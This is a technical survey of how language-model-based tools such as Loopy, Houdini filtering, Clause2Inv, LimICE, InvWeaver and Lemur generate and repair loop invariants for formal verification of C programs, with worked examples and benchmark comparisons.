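Kamath and colleagues' tool, Loopy, sends the program to the model several times and checks each completion as a whole. If one of them proves the program correct, Loopy stops. Otherwise it pools the candidates from all the completions and runs Houdini on them. Before running Houdini, Loopy deletes the candidates that Frama-C cannot parse, because Frama-C cannot check the invariants in a file that contains a syntax error.

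The main experiment compared two prompts on the 469 single-loop C programs, none of which uses arrays or pointers. GPT-4 generated 15 completions for each prompt. The basic prompt contained the program, a request for loop invariants and the required format. The detailed prompt also explained what an invariant is and suggested what to look for, such as upper and lower bounds on each variable.

| Method | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
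|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer checking | 237 (51%) | 293 (62%) |
| Filtering | 327 (70%) | 383 (82%) |
| Filtering and repair | not tested | 398 (85%) |

Filtering with Houdini let Loopy prove 90 more programs with either prompt. Loopy runs Houdini only after every completion has failed, so no single completion could prove any of these programs. The detailed prompt let Loopy prove 56 more programs than the other prompt, both with and without filtering.

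The summary at the start of the 2024 paper compares 237 programs with 398, a difference that combines the effects of all three changes. Of the 161 additional programs, 56 are due to the prompt, 90 to filtering and 15 to repair. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* also reports the combined rise, from 50.5% to 84.9%. Filtering accounts for a little over half of the gain.

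The 15 programs gained from repair are a net figure, because the rounds of repair replaced seven completions. The researchers chose this split because the results without repair had begun to level off at about eight completions. The experiment therefore shows that a round of repair was somewhat more useful than another completion at that point. A second run might give a different number, because the gain was only three percentage points and the model answers differently each time.

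In one program, repair produced loop invariants that deletion could not. The variable x starts at 1, and y has no initial value. The loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x, repeating until x exceeds 10. The goal is to prove y < 10. GPT-4 proposed the invariants y < 10 and y = 10 − (x − 1). Both are true after the first pass, but y can have any value on entry to the loop, so neither has to hold there and Houdini would delete them. In the fourth round of repair, GPT-4 added "x = 1 or" to each invariant, and Frama-C verified the program.

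The detailed prompt helped in a similar way. One program in the study alternates between adding 1 to i and adding 1 to j, depending on a variable b, and ends by asserting that i = j. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the bounds on the loop counter and the counter's relation to b, but nothing about i and j. The detailed prompt recommended implications for code with conditions, and GPT-4 then gave two statements that were sufficient to prove the assertion: i = j if b is 0, and i = j − 1 if b is 1.

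The detailed prompt also included an instruction to split compound invariants into their parts. This helps because Houdini keeps or deletes each candidate as a unit. If a model writes "x + y = n and y < n" as one candidate, Houdini deletes the useful first half along with the false second half.

### Other models and other tools

Filtering reduced the differences between models. With the detailed prompt and 15 completions, GPT-3.5 with filtering proved 370 programs, only 13 fewer than GPT-4. It also proved 31 programs that GPT-4 did not, so the two models together proved 414. Houdini does not depend on where a candidate came from, so it could filter candidates from both models in a single pool.

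These models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for showing what filtering added to their performance. Wei and colleagues later dropped this kind of filtering and checked each answer directly.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Loopy with Lemur, a tool that strengthens, repairs or abandons the model's proposals. They could not get Lemur to run, so they tested Loopy on the programs from the Lemur paper with the same budget of model queries. Overall accuracy was similar, with Loopy proving 103 of 133 programs in one group to Lemur's 107, and each proving 26 of 50 in the other. But Lemur's result can depend on the order of the model's proposals, and the researchers were unsure whether it would always find an invariant even if the model had supplied all the parts. Houdini is guaranteed to find one in that case if the verifier decides every condition.

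Ultimate Automizer, which uses no language model, proved 430 of the 469 programs, while Loopy proved 398. But Loopy proved 31 programs that Ultimate Automizer missed, so the two tools together proved 461, or 98%.

In one of these 31 programs, i starts at 0 and each pass through the loop adds a number between 1 and 999,999 to it, while k counts the passes. The loop ends when i reaches 1,000,000, and the goal is to show that k is at most 1,000,000. Loopy found the invariant "k ≤ 1,000,000 and k ≤ i". Proving the first part requires the second, because the loop runs only while i is below 1,000,000, so k ≤ i means that k is also below 1,000,000 before it increases by 1.

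Ultimate was also much faster. On 50 randomly selected programs, it averaged 23 seconds per program, while Loopy averaged 186, including 120 for the language model. The timing test did not include repair. Loopy generated and checked all 15 completions and ran Houdini only if they all failed. So the 186 seconds do not apply to the version that proved 398 programs.

It would make sense to run Ultimate first, then use Loopy on the programs Ultimate fails on. Ultimate failed on 39, and Loopy would prove 31 of them.

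### Arrays, recursion and termination

The 2024 paper also tested Loopy on three other kinds of problem. Its summary gives these figures for the number of programs solved:

| Problem | Programs | GPT-4, basic prompt | Loopy | Ultimate | Loopy or Ultimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop, no arrays | 469 | 237 | 398 | 430 | 461 |
| Arrays or pointers | 169 | 60 | 127 | 12 | 128 |
| Recursion | 31 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
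| Termination | 281 | 49 | 181 | 236 | 255 |

According to the detailed description, Loopy used eight completions and Houdini in all of the array tests, including the one with the basic prompt. The detailed prompt raised the number of programs from 60 to 102, and further instructions about arrays raised it to 127. This increase therefore measures the effect of prompting, although the column for GPT-4 suggests that part of the gain comes from Loopy's algorithms. The paper has no result for arrays without Houdini, so it does not show how much filtering helped there.

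The instructions about arrays addressed a specific omission from GPT-4's invariants. One program sets every element of an array to 3, subtracts 1 or 2 from each element in a second loop, and then asserts that no element exceeds 2. The second loop's invariant must describe both the elements the loop has changed and those it has not reached. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4 left out the fact that the remaining elements still have their old values. When instructed to include this fact, GPT-4 did, and the proof succeeded.

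More instructions did not help on every program, since some of the 102 proved earlier are not among the 127. Of the 42 programs that remained unproved, 9 already had correct and sufficient invariants that Frama-C could not verify. Loopy's clearest advantage over Ultimate was on arrays, where Ultimate proved only 12 programs, including one that Loopy did not.

For recursive programs, the model has to propose preconditions and postconditions for each function. In one example, two functions call each other to determine whether a number is odd or even, so the postcondition of each depends on that of the other. Loopy solved 16 of 31 recursive programs, two more than GPT-4 with the basic prompt. The difference is too small to show that any particular technique helped.

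To prove that a loop terminates, the model has to find a ranking function (also called a loop variant). Loopy prompts the model for a ranking function, then requests five completions with invariants that might support it. Houdini filters these invariants to their largest inductive subset, which Frama-C uses to check the ranking function. If the check fails, Loopy tries another ranking function, up to five in total. Keeping the largest inductive subset is useful because nobody knows beforehand which invariants the ranking function will need.

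A basic prompt for ranking functions solved 133 of the 281 programs. Some loops need a list of expressions instead of a single one. In one such loop, each pass lowers z by 1, adds z to y, and adds either y or z to x, until x is negative. At first x may rise, but z eventually becomes negative, which makes y fall until it is negative too. From then on, x has to fall. Explaining the general form of these lists in the prompt raised the total to 170, and explaining the form with successive phases raised it to 181.

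All three of these results included Houdini, so the rise from 133 to 181 is again an effect of prompting. The paper does not describe the run that produced the figure of 49 in the summary. The rise from 49 to 133 may be partly due to filtering, but that effect cannot be separated from the other differences.

### What deletion cannot fix

Apart from the 10 programs on which Frama-C rejected a correct set of invariants, Loopy failed on 61 of the 469 single-loop programs. For these, Kamath and colleagues worked out the simplest sufficient invariant they could find and classified the programs by what was missing:

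- 44 needed an "or" between conditions.
- 9 needed a more precise statement than the model had given.
- 5 needed a single statement that related at least three variables.
- 3 needed reasoning about floating-point numbers.

The classification is partly subjective because a program can have several suitable invariants. GPT-4 also solved other programs in each group, so none of these features always prevented it from finding a solution.

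Most of the 44 programs have either a loop that behaves differently in successive phases or a goal that depends on whether the loop runs at all. In one, x and y start at 0 and rise together until x reaches 50, after which x keeps rising while y falls. Once y is negative, one last pass sets a flag that ends the loop, with x = 99 and y = −2.

Before that last pass, y = x holds while x is below 50, and y = 98 − x holds afterwards. If a model proposes these two equations as separate candidates, Houdini deletes both in the first round, although each is correct for half of the loop. The equation y = 98 − x is false on entry, when both variables are 0, and y = x fails the preservation check because a pass that starts with both at 49 ends with x = 50 and y = 48. The proof needs them joined as "x is from 0 to 49 and y = x, or x is from 50 to 99 and y = 98 − x", with a third case for the last pass.

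Houdini can keep a candidate of this form if the model writes it, but it cannot build one from the parts. The final pool is always a list of statements joined by "and". This restriction makes the algorithm fast. Flanagan and Leino note that allowing other combinations would increase the maximum number of rounds from linear to exponential. Five statements have 32 subsets, but "and", "or" and "not" can combine them into more than four billion logically different conditions. Later methods that join fragments with "or" therefore have to choose which combinations to try.

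## Recombining fragments of wrong answers

Some newer tools build the "or" combinations that Houdini cannot. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Clause2Inv*, give a small example of a loop that needs one. Here n can be any integer:

```
x = 0;
while (x < n) {
    x = x + 1;
}
// target property: if n ≥ 0, then x = n
```

Houdini removes the candidate "x ≤ n" because it is false on entry if n is −1, and removes "x = 0" because it is false after the first pass if n is positive. Joined as "x ≤ n or x = 0", they complete the proof. The joined formula holds on entry because x is 0. It holds after each pass because a pass runs only if x < n, which leaves x at most n. When the loop ends, x is at least n. If x ≤ n, then x equals n. If x = 0, then n is at most 0, so a non-negative n must also be 0 and therefore equal x.

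A tool that builds such formulas has to search a very large number of combinations, so it needs a way to reject most of them without calling the solver.

### Rejecting candidates with stored counterexamples

The usual way comes from the ICE framework (short for "implication counterexamples"), which dates from 2014. A learner proposes candidates, and a teacher, in practice an SMT solver, checks each one and returns a counterexample if it fails. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, define three kinds, one for each condition on an invariant:

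- A positive counterexample is a state that can occur on entry but in which the candidate is false. Every later candidate must be true in it.
- A negative counterexample is a state in which the loop has ended and the candidate is true, but the target property is false. Every later candidate must be false in it.
- An inductive counterexample is a pair of states, where one pass leads from the first to the second. The candidate is true in the first and false in the second. Every later candidate must be false in the first or true in the second.

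Suppose the solver has already rejected three candidates for the example. It refuted "x ≤ n" with the positive counterexample n = −1, x = 0. It refuted "x = 0" with a pass that starts at n = 1, x = 0 and ends at n = 1, x = 1. It refuted "x ≥ 0", which is inductive but too weak, with the negative counterexample n = 0, x = 1. The table shows how these counterexamples affect the six formulas that join two of the three statements.

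| Candidate | Positive | Inductive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ n and x = 0 | fails | fails | passes |
| x ≤ n and x ≥ 0 | fails | passes | passes |
| x = 0 and x ≥ 0 | passes | fails | passes |
| x ≤ n or x ≥ 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| x = 0 or x ≥ 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| x ≤ n or x = 0 | passes | passes | passes |

Filling in the table takes only substitution and arithmetic. The solver has to check only the last formula. This check is still necessary because three counterexamples cover only a few of the possible states.

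Inductive counterexamples come in pairs because the solver does not establish whether the program ever reaches the first state. If it does, the invariant must admit both states; otherwise, it may exclude the first. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (2015) treats invariants as sets of states to prove that a teacher cannot guide a learner to an invariant with only positive and negative examples. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) lists Houdini among the ICE learners.

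In the standard framework, the learner receives no information about the program except these examples, as *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (2022) explains. A language model can read the code, so it can suggest statements that no counterexample points to.

### Keeping the pieces that hold for ten passes

*LLM Meets Bounded Model Checking* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents LaM4Inv, which splits failed answers into pieces and keeps those that appear to be true. It inserts each piece into the program as an assertion before the loop and at the start and end of every pass. A bounded model checker then unrolls the loop 10 times and searches for an execution that violates the assertion. If it finds none, LaM4Inv keeps the piece. It joins the kept pieces with "and" and submits the result to an SMT solver. If the combined answer also fails,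 the language model receives the counterexample and the name of the violated condition, and the process repeats.

In one program, lo starts at 0 and hi starts at twice mid, which is positive. Each pass of the loop raises lo by 1 and lowers hi and mid by 1, until mid reaches 0. The goal is to prove that lo = hi when the loop ends. All four answers the researchers print are inadequate, but one contains mid ≥ 0 and another consists of hi − lo = 2·mid, and together these two statements prove the goal.

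Houdini would keep hi − lo = 2·mid because it is inductive. Wu and colleagues argue that a solver would have discarded it because of the state lo = 0, mid = −1, hi = −2, which the program never reaches, but that state is a negative counterexample, which means that the statement is too weak on its own. Bounded model checking has an advantage over Houdini for statements that are true but not yet inductive. In the loop that moves x into y, Houdini deletes "y ≤ n" if the pool lacks "x + y = n". LaM4Inv keeps "y ≤ n", and a later answer may supply "x + y = n".

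The disadvantage is that the checker covers only the first ten iterations. In the same loop, "y ≤ 10" passes the check but is false for larger n. The published algorithm never removes a piece it has kept, so this one would make every later combination incorrect. LaM4Inv could then succeed only if the model wrote a complete invariant itself.

Loops with long phases are especially difficult. In one test program, x counts from 0 to 1,000,000, while y rises for the first half and falls for the second. The model proposed a formula that was correct only for the first half, and the checker would have needed more than 500,000 passes to detect the error.

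LaM4Inv treats an answer that contains "or" as a single piece and never uses "or" to join pieces. One test program adds 2 to x on each pass if y is even and 1 if y is odd, and stops when x reaches 99 or more. The model's formula was correct except that it also required x to be odd whenever y is odd. Deleting that requirement would have fixed the formula, but LaM4Inv discarded all of it. The researchers thought testing every combination of parts inside such formulas would take too much computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

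With GPT-4-Turbo, LaM4Inv solved 309 of 316 problems in the original tests. Without the bounded model checker, and so with no filtering or recombination, it solved 275, or 34 fewer. The paper does not test Houdini as a replacement filter. Removing the solver's feedback and the accompanying advice from the prompts reduced the number solved by 63. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the filter added 23 solved problems, but the feedback added only 6.

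### Asking only for simple statements

Clause2Inv leaves all the logical connectives to a search program. It prompts a language model for single comparisons, such as "x ≤ n", and does not allow "and", "or" or "if". Cao and colleagues reason that models are good at brainstorming but poor at logic, and that the parts of a correct invariant often appear long before they are combined. For example, on the small loop above, the older reinforcement learning tool Code2Inv included "x ≤ n" in its 12th guess and "x = 0" in its 13th, but did not join them with "or" until its 225th.

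Clause2Inv searches as follows:

1. Join every new statement with every stored formula, once with "and" and once with "or".
2. Discard the results that fail any stored counterexample.
3. Send the shortest remaining formula to the solver.
4. If it fails, store both the formula and the new counterexample, and join the formula with the others in the store.
5. When no formula remains, ask the model for more statements and direct its attention to the condition that failed last.

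In step 4, Clause2Inv chooses the connective based on how the formula failed. A formula that is false on entry is too strict, so Clause2Inv loosens it with "or". A formula that does not imply the target property is too weak, so Clause2Inv tightens it with "and". After a preservation failure, it tries both. Failed formulas go back into the store, so the search can build longer ones from them.

For the small loop, the model first supplied "x ≤ n" but not "x = 0". The solver rejected "x ≤ n" on loop entry, so Clause2Inv prompted the model to focus on the precondition. The model supplied "x = 0" in the third round, and the search found the invariant after a total of 10.8 seconds.

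Using GPT-4o mini, Clause2Inv solved 312 of the 316 linear problems and 44 of the 50 nonlinear ones, which involve products of variables. Cao and colleagues also attached their search to four older tools that use no language model. With it, Code2Inv solved 252 linear problems instead of 210, and its average time fell from 137.6 seconds to 17.8. The other three tools each solved between 49 and 82 more problems. Some of these gains may not come from recombining old guesses, because the researchers also supplied the search with randomly generated statements.

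### Proving one lemma at a time

Clause2Inv accepts a formula only if it meets all three conditions at once. In the loop where y rises and then falls, the proof can instead proceed through three lemmas, or intermediate results:

1. x ≥ 500,000 or y = x.
2. x < 500,000 or y = 1,000,000 − x.
3. x ≤ 1,000,000.

When the loop ends, x is 1,000,000, so the second lemma implies the goal, y = 0. No lemma proves this on its own, so each has negative counterexamples. If the store contains one of a lemma's negative counterexamples, Clause2Inv discards that lemma before it reaches the solver.

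LimICE, the tool by Fan and colleagues, looks for one lemma at a time. A new lemma must hold on entry to the loop, and every pass through the loop must preserve it, but the solver may assume the lemmas already proved. The second lemma can't be proved without this assumption. A pass that starts at x = 499,999 and y = 0 ends at x = 500,000 and y = 1, where the second lemma is false. The first lemma excludes that starting state because it requires y to be 499,999 when x is 499,999. The order of proof therefore matters, although the final invariant is all the lemmas joined by "and".

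A lemma must still agree with every positive and inductive counterexample, but it now has to exclude only one of the negative ones. Once LimICE has proved a lemma, it deletes the negative counterexamples that the lemma excludes and the inductive ones whose first state violates it. This is safe because the final invariant already rules out those states. Here, proving the first lemma removes the pair that starts at x = 499,999 and y = 0, so the second lemma becomes eligible again.

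To keep the search small, LimICE joins at most two simple statements with "or", then joins the resulting clauses with "and". Some of the statements are comparisons supplied by the model, as in Clause2Inv. Others come from a "warm start", which copies the precondition, the target property and the branch conditions from the program and adds the negations of the branch conditions. If the model starts to repeat itself, LimICE gives it the lemmas proved so far and prompts it to explain why they do not prove the target and to supply statements that would fill the gap.

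If the search finds no new candidate, LimICE runs ICE-DT, a program that learns decision trees from counterexamples. The tree classifies a state by a series of tests, such as y ≤ 4, and each path that ends in "true" becomes one alternative of an "or". *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues, 2017) describes a related learner that runs in polynomial time and favours small trees. ICE-DT can find constants and combinations that do not appear in the model's answers, as long as the conditions are linear.

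One program in the study needed both methods. It starts with x = 0, y = 10 and z = 0. Each pass through the loop sets z to 0 if x equals y and otherwise adds 1 to z. It then adds 1 to x, subtracts 1 from y, and replaces each result with its remainder after division by 10. The goal is to prove that z ≤ 5. LimICE first found five lemmas, such as x ≤ 9 and y ≥ 0, and ICE-DT then supplied the missing bounds on y + z, with separate bounds for y ≤ 4 and y > 4. The proof took 15.1 seconds. It depends on remainders never being negative, which is how SMT solvers define them. In C, the remainder of −1 divided by 10 is −1, so y can become negative and z can exceed 5.

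### How much recombination adds

Fan and colleagues ran all three tools with the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, and a limit of 600 seconds per problem. Each tool's time is an average over the problems it solved.

| Tool | Linear, of 367 | Time | Nonlinear, of 50 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimICE | 349 | 15.2 s | 47 | 8.8 s |
| Clause2Inv | 311 | 23.7 s | 38 | 23.5 s |
| LaM4Inv | 292 | 28.0 s | 31 | 40.7 s |

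The researchers corrected errors in the existing benchmarks and removed trivial or redundant cases, which made the set slightly harder. They also added 54 linear problems of their own. LimICE solved 37 of these, Clause2Inv 22 and LaM4Inv 18. The older tools' scores on the original 316 problems are therefore not directly comparable with these results.

LimICE's lead also includes the effects of the warm start and the tree learner. A separate experiment tested the search alone by switching off everything else and giving LimICE and Clause2Inv the same statements from DeepSeek. The researchers recorded ten rounds of statements, repeated this five times and averaged the results. After ten rounds, LimICE's incremental search, which proves lemmas one at a time, had solved 309 linear problems and 46 nonlinear ones, compared with 298 and 36 for Clause2Inv's search. It made about as many solver calls,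 averaging 4.7 against 4.9 on the linear problems and 9.9 against 10.1 on the nonlinear ones. The gain of 11 linear problems was far smaller than LimICE's lead of 38 in the main comparison.

The added components probably account for most of the rest of the lead. The table shows how many of the 367 linear problems LimICE solved with different parts switched on.

| Version | Solved | Time |
|---|---|---|
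| Model writes complete invariants | 195 | 37.1 s |
| Lemma search only | 322 | 21.0 s |
| Search and explanation of failures | 333 | 21.5 s |
| Search and tree learner | 339 | 12.1 s |
| Search and warm start | 342 | 14.6 s |
| All components | 349 | 15.2 s |

The largest single addition was the warm start, which copies conditions from the program without using a language model. It added 20 problems, while asking the model to explain the failure added 11. Searching for combinations still made the biggest difference overall, since the first two rows differ by 127. Stronger models may narrow that gap, which is why Wei and colleagues object to such machinery.

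A small model benefits most from the help. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LimICE solved 326 linear problems in an average of 34.4 seconds, compared with 258 in 91.4 seconds for Clause2Inv and 221 in 159.3 seconds for LaM4Inv. ICE-DT completed 39 of LimICE's 326 proofs, and without any language model it solved 247 of the 367 problems in the main test. The linear score is therefore weaker evidence of the small model's ability than it seems. On nonlinear problems, where ICE-DT completed none of the proofs, LimICE's score fell from 47 to 32, only four more than Clause2Inv solved with the same small model.

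### Where the search runs out

The number of combinations grows quickly. For one program whose behaviour changes at x = 2,500, 7,500 and 12,500, LimICE had collected 91 simple statements by the time it found a proof with seven lemmas. Those 91 statements form 4,095 pairs joined by "or". With the single statements included, there are more than 10^21 ways to choose seven clauses for a complete invariant, too many to test one by one. Finding one lemma at a time avoids most of this growth, but joining three statements with "or" would still produce too many candidates, so LimICE leaves such cases to the tree learner.

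In *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the program's branches to narrow the search. Their tool, CLOVER, prompts the model for a separate formula for each possible path through the loop body and one for the exit, then joins these with "or". If the solver returns a counterexample, CLOVER identifies the branch it belongs to and has the model revise only that branch's formula. The researchers point out that Clause2Inv may discard a formula that is correct for one branch because it fails in another. CLOVER solved 35 of 54 programs with several phases, while the best other tool based on a language model solved 29 and the best traditional tool solved 22. The comparison included LaM4Inv, Clause2Inv and the tool by Li and colleagues, but not LimICE.

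Like Houdini, these searches depend on the statements they are given, although ICE-DT can work out some missing ones from the counterexamples.

Most of the test programs are also very small. LaM4Inv took 99 problems from a verification competition, excluding programs with arrays, pointers, nested loops or multiple loops, and any longer than 100 lines. The paper describes its benchmarks as resembling "toy problems". Success rates above 90% on such sets are weak evidence of performance on ordinary software, where one loop often prepares the data for another.

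### Loops that depend on each other

If a program has several loops, the verifier may report a failure in one loop when the fault is in another. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sorting program. Its outer loop takes the next element of an array, and its inner loop swaps that element leftwards until it is in the right place. The outer loop's invariant is that the array is sorted up to position "up". This is true, but the verifier cannot show that a pass of the outer loop preserves it unless the inner loop's invariants guarantee a sorted result.

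Existing tools found that the elements to the left of the moving element are sorted. Two more facts are necessary. The first is that the elements from the moving one up to position "up" are also sorted. When the inner loop stops, the moving element is either at the front or no smaller than its left neighbour, so the two sorted parts form a single sorted sequence. But a swap moves an element from the left part into the right part, which stays sorted only if that element is not too large. The second fact is therefore that nothing to the left of the moving element is larger than anything to its right. Neither fact is closely related to the inner loop in isolation, so a model that processes one loop at a time is unlikely to propose them.

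InvWeaver first builds a graph of which loops rely on each other's invariants. When a check fails, it works backwards through the code to compute the weakest precondition. In the sorting program, this is what the inner loop must guarantee for the outer invariant to still hold. InvWeaver then prompts the model with this formula to identify which loop caused the failure and whether its invariant should be stronger or weaker. The model revises that loop's invariants, and the verifier checks them. Here, the first repair adds the fact about the right part. That causes a new failure inside the inner loop, and the next repair adds the comparison between left and right.

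Houdini would delete the first addition as soon as it failed. InvWeaver's "delayed filtering" keeps a failing candidate until the number of repair attempts exceeds the length of the longest cycle through its loop in the graph. This leaves time to add the other statements that the candidate depends on.

With GPT-5.5, InvWeaver solved 72 of 82 programs with several loops. AutoSpec, which also combines a language model with program analysis, solved 40, and LaM4Inv solved 36 with the same model. InvWeaver averaged 257 seconds per solved program, AutoSpec 135 and LaM4Inv 836. Of the 82 programs, 58 came from an algorithms textbook. InvWeaver solved 48 of these, and LaM4Inv solved 17.

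Part of the difference from LaM4Inv comes from the checkers. LaM4Inv uses a bounded model checker that often fails on memory structures and on statements about all elements of an array, while InvWeaver uses Frama-C. Results on single-loop programs suggest how much the checker matters. On 43 older numerical programs, InvWeaver solved 41 and LaM4Inv solved 39. On 27 textbook programs with only one loop, where no information has to pass between loops, InvWeaver solved all 27 and LaM4Inv solved 8.

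InvWeaver's ablations are better evidence for its method, because the checker stays the same. With GPT-5.5, InvWeaver solved 140 of all 152 programs, including those with a single loop. It solved 110 when the model received only the list of failed invariants, without the formula from the backward analysis or the targeted repairs. It solved 117 when it ignored the dependencies between loops while requesting the first invariants. The paper has no separate test of delayed filtering, so it is unclear how many of the 140 proofs depended on keeping failed candidates longer.

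## Returning errors to the model for repair

If the proof needs a statement that no earlier answer contains, the tool has to prompt the model again, usually with a report of what failed. In tests by Akhond and colleagues, adding a counterexample to the report raised GPT-4o's repair rate from 6% to 16%.

### What a verifier can report

A verifier can reject a candidate for several reasons, which call for different changes. The examples in the table come from the loop that moves x into y, where the goal is y = n.

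| Report | Candidate | Counterexample | Suitable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | y += 1 | none | Write a formula that does not change y |
| False on entry | y = n | n = 5, x = 5, y = 0 | Weaken or drop it |
| Not preserved | x = n | n = 5, x = 5, y = 0 | Weaken or drop it |
| Not preserved | y ≤ n | n = 5, x = 1, y = 5 | Keep it and add x + y = n |
| Insufficient | x + y = n | n = 5, x = −1, y = 6 | Keep it and add x ≥ 0 |
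| Unknown | any | none | Rephrase it or allow more time |

Preservation failures are ambiguous because the verifier reports the same kind of error for "x = n", which is false, and "y ≤ n", which is true but needs another statement to support it. The model should drop the first and add the missing statement for the second.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the model that proposed "k = 0 or j = 2k + 2" was told that the loop did not preserve this candidate. It then either deleted the candidate or weakened it to the statement that j − 2k − 2 is a multiple of 4, instead of adding the missing variable, flag. The loop preserves the weaker statement, but that statement is not enough to prove the goal.

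InvWeaver, Wu and colleagues' tool for programs with several loops, asks the model to diagnose the direction of the change before requesting a repair. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, InvWeaver solved 117 of 152 programs using this diagnosis and the repairs based on it, compared with 76 when the model received only a list of failed invariants. The average time per solved program was also higher with the diagnosis and repairs, at 350 seconds instead of 58, although the higher average probably includes harder programs.

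### Why "correct but insufficient" gives the model little to work with

If the invariants are correct but insufficient for the proof, the model has to find a missing one, and the verifier's error report does not indicate where to look.

For the program that raises or lowers a by 1 in each of m passes, such a report led GPT-4o to replace its useful bound on a with the goal, −m ≤ a ≤ m. The report linked only the goal to the failure, and GPT-4o did not add the missing bound, j ≤ m + 1.

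The replacement failed only because it lacked the old bound. With both statements, a pass starts with a ≤ j − 1 and j ≤ m, so a can rise by 1 without exceeding m. The same argument works for the lower bound. Pooling the two answers and running Houdini would therefore have completed the proof.

A counterexample gives the model more information but still allows many repairs. For example, the bounds j ≤ 4 and a ≤ 3 each exclude the counterexample m = 1, j = 5, a = 4, but both are false for larger m. A model that reacts only to the reported numbers can easily choose such a bound.

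### Lemur: turning a proposal into a subgoal

Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023), in *Lemur*, made repair part of a search through a chain of goals. Their tool starts with the target property as its goal and proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier tries to prove the goal. If it returns "unknown", Lemur prompts the model for properties that might help.
2. Lemur picks one of these properties and has the verifier check whether the goal follows from it.
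3. If the goal follows, the property becomes a subgoal, and Lemur tries to prove it in the same way.
4. If the verifier can't derive the goal, Lemur returns the property to the model as "too weak". If the verifier refutes the subgoal, Lemur returns it as "incorrect".
5. If the verifier can neither prove nor refute a subgoal, Lemur backtracks to the previous goal and tries another property.

For step 2, Lemur changes the program so that any execution stops at the point where the assumed property is false. The verifier then checks whether the goal holds in all remaining executions.

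The paper's example is a loop that starts with x = 0 and adds 4 on each pass, with the goal x ≠ 30. The model might first propose that x is even, which is true but too weak to prove the goal, because 30 is also even. When told that the property is too weak, the model proposes that x is divisible by 4. This property implies the goal, since 30 is not divisible by 4, and is easy to prove because each pass preserves it. It also holds after overflow, since x is a 32-bit number that wraps around at a multiple of 4. In the 2023 software verification competition, 19 of 24 tools failed on a similar program.

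The model might instead propose that x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The goal also follows if Lemur assumes this, but only because the assumption is false when x is 0, so every execution stops at once. Lemur then has to prove the proposal without assuming it. The verifier can't, so Lemur tries another property.

This requirement keeps Lemur sound. Lemur normally accepts the target property only when the verifier has proved the last subgoal with no assumptions. Each subgoal implies the goal before it, so proving the last one also proves the target property. A refutation is also reliable because assumptions only remove executions, so any remaining execution that violates the goal also exists in the original program.

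Lemur can sometimes use a subgoal that it has not proved. Suppose that in any single execution the subgoal is either true every time the program reaches its line or false every time. If the verifier can prove the goal both from the subgoal and from its negation, the two proofs cover every execution.

To make sure the search ends, Lemur limits the number of proposals per goal and requires each new property to apply to an earlier line of the program than the goal it supports.

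With GPT-4, Lemur solved 107 of the 133 programs in Code2Inv, a benchmark of single-loop programs. The verifier ESBMC solved 68 without a model. The researchers also chose 47 short competition programs that neither ESBMC nor another verifier, Ultimate Automizer, could solve in 10 minutes. Lemur solved 25 of these within 15 minutes each, and the two verifiers solved one each.

Wu and colleagues also ran Lemur without the repair rules three times on the 47 programs. It solved 19, 20 and 20, compared with 25, 24 and 24 with repair. Both versions had the same time limit, but the one without repair may have made fewer attempts, because the published algorithm requests fresh proposals only once per goal and can run out of them before time runs out. A second batch of fresh proposals might have closed some of the gap.

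### Returning counterexamples to o1 and o3-mini

Bharti and colleagues say Lemur puts counterexamples into its prompts, but Lemur's printed repair prompt includes only the previous answer and the words "incorrect" or "too weak". Their own tool gives the model the C program, its control-flow graph and a template for the solver query. If Z3 rejects the proposed invariant, the next prompt contains all earlier proposals and either the counterexample or, if Z3 could not read the formula, the error message. The tool allows five attempts per program.

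The researchers tested three OpenAI reasoning models on the same 133 programs and reported that each solved all of them.

| Model | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.5 s |
| o1-mini | 128 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 14.5 s |
| o3-mini | 95 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 25.9 s |

The perfect score is hard to reconcile with earlier work. *CLN2INV* (Ryan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) removed nine of the 133 programs because some permitted inputs violate the target property. No suitable invariant can exist for such a program, because an inductive statement must hold in the final state of every execution, including one that violates the property, and so cannot imply the property. A sound check could therefore accept invariants for at most 124 programs. Either Bharti and colleagues used corrected versions of the nine, which they do not mention, or their checker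 accepted some invariants it should have rejected.

One of their printed repairs raises a similar doubt. The candidate sn = i − 1 was too weak, and the model changed it to "i ≥ 1 and sn = i − 1 and i ≤ size + 1". The new formula implies that size is at least 0, so it is guaranteed to hold on entry only if the program rules out negative sizes. The paper mentions no such precondition.

Even if the scores are right, they mostly show how good the models' first answers were. o1 achieved its result without repair. Repair may have helped o3-mini on 38 programs, but the study did not test whether o3-mini would also have solved them by trying again without the counterexamples.

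### LORIS: finding the false step in the model's reasoning

The tool that Li and colleagues built, LORIS, returns a specific mistake in the model's reasoning. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes invariants, and Frama-C checks them.
2. If the check fails, LORIS selects one failed condition. It deals with entry failures first, then preservation failures, then insufficiency.
3. The model writes a proof of that condition in ordinary language, divided into numbered steps.
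4. In a separate session, a model translates each step into logical implications. A comment links each implication to the sentence it came from.
5. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether each implication is valid and whether its premise follows from the facts already known.
6. LORIS returns the false steps to the model and requests new invariants.

Frama-C has just failed to prove the condition in step 3, so a proof of it should contain a mistake, unless the condition is true and Frama-C was unable to prove it.

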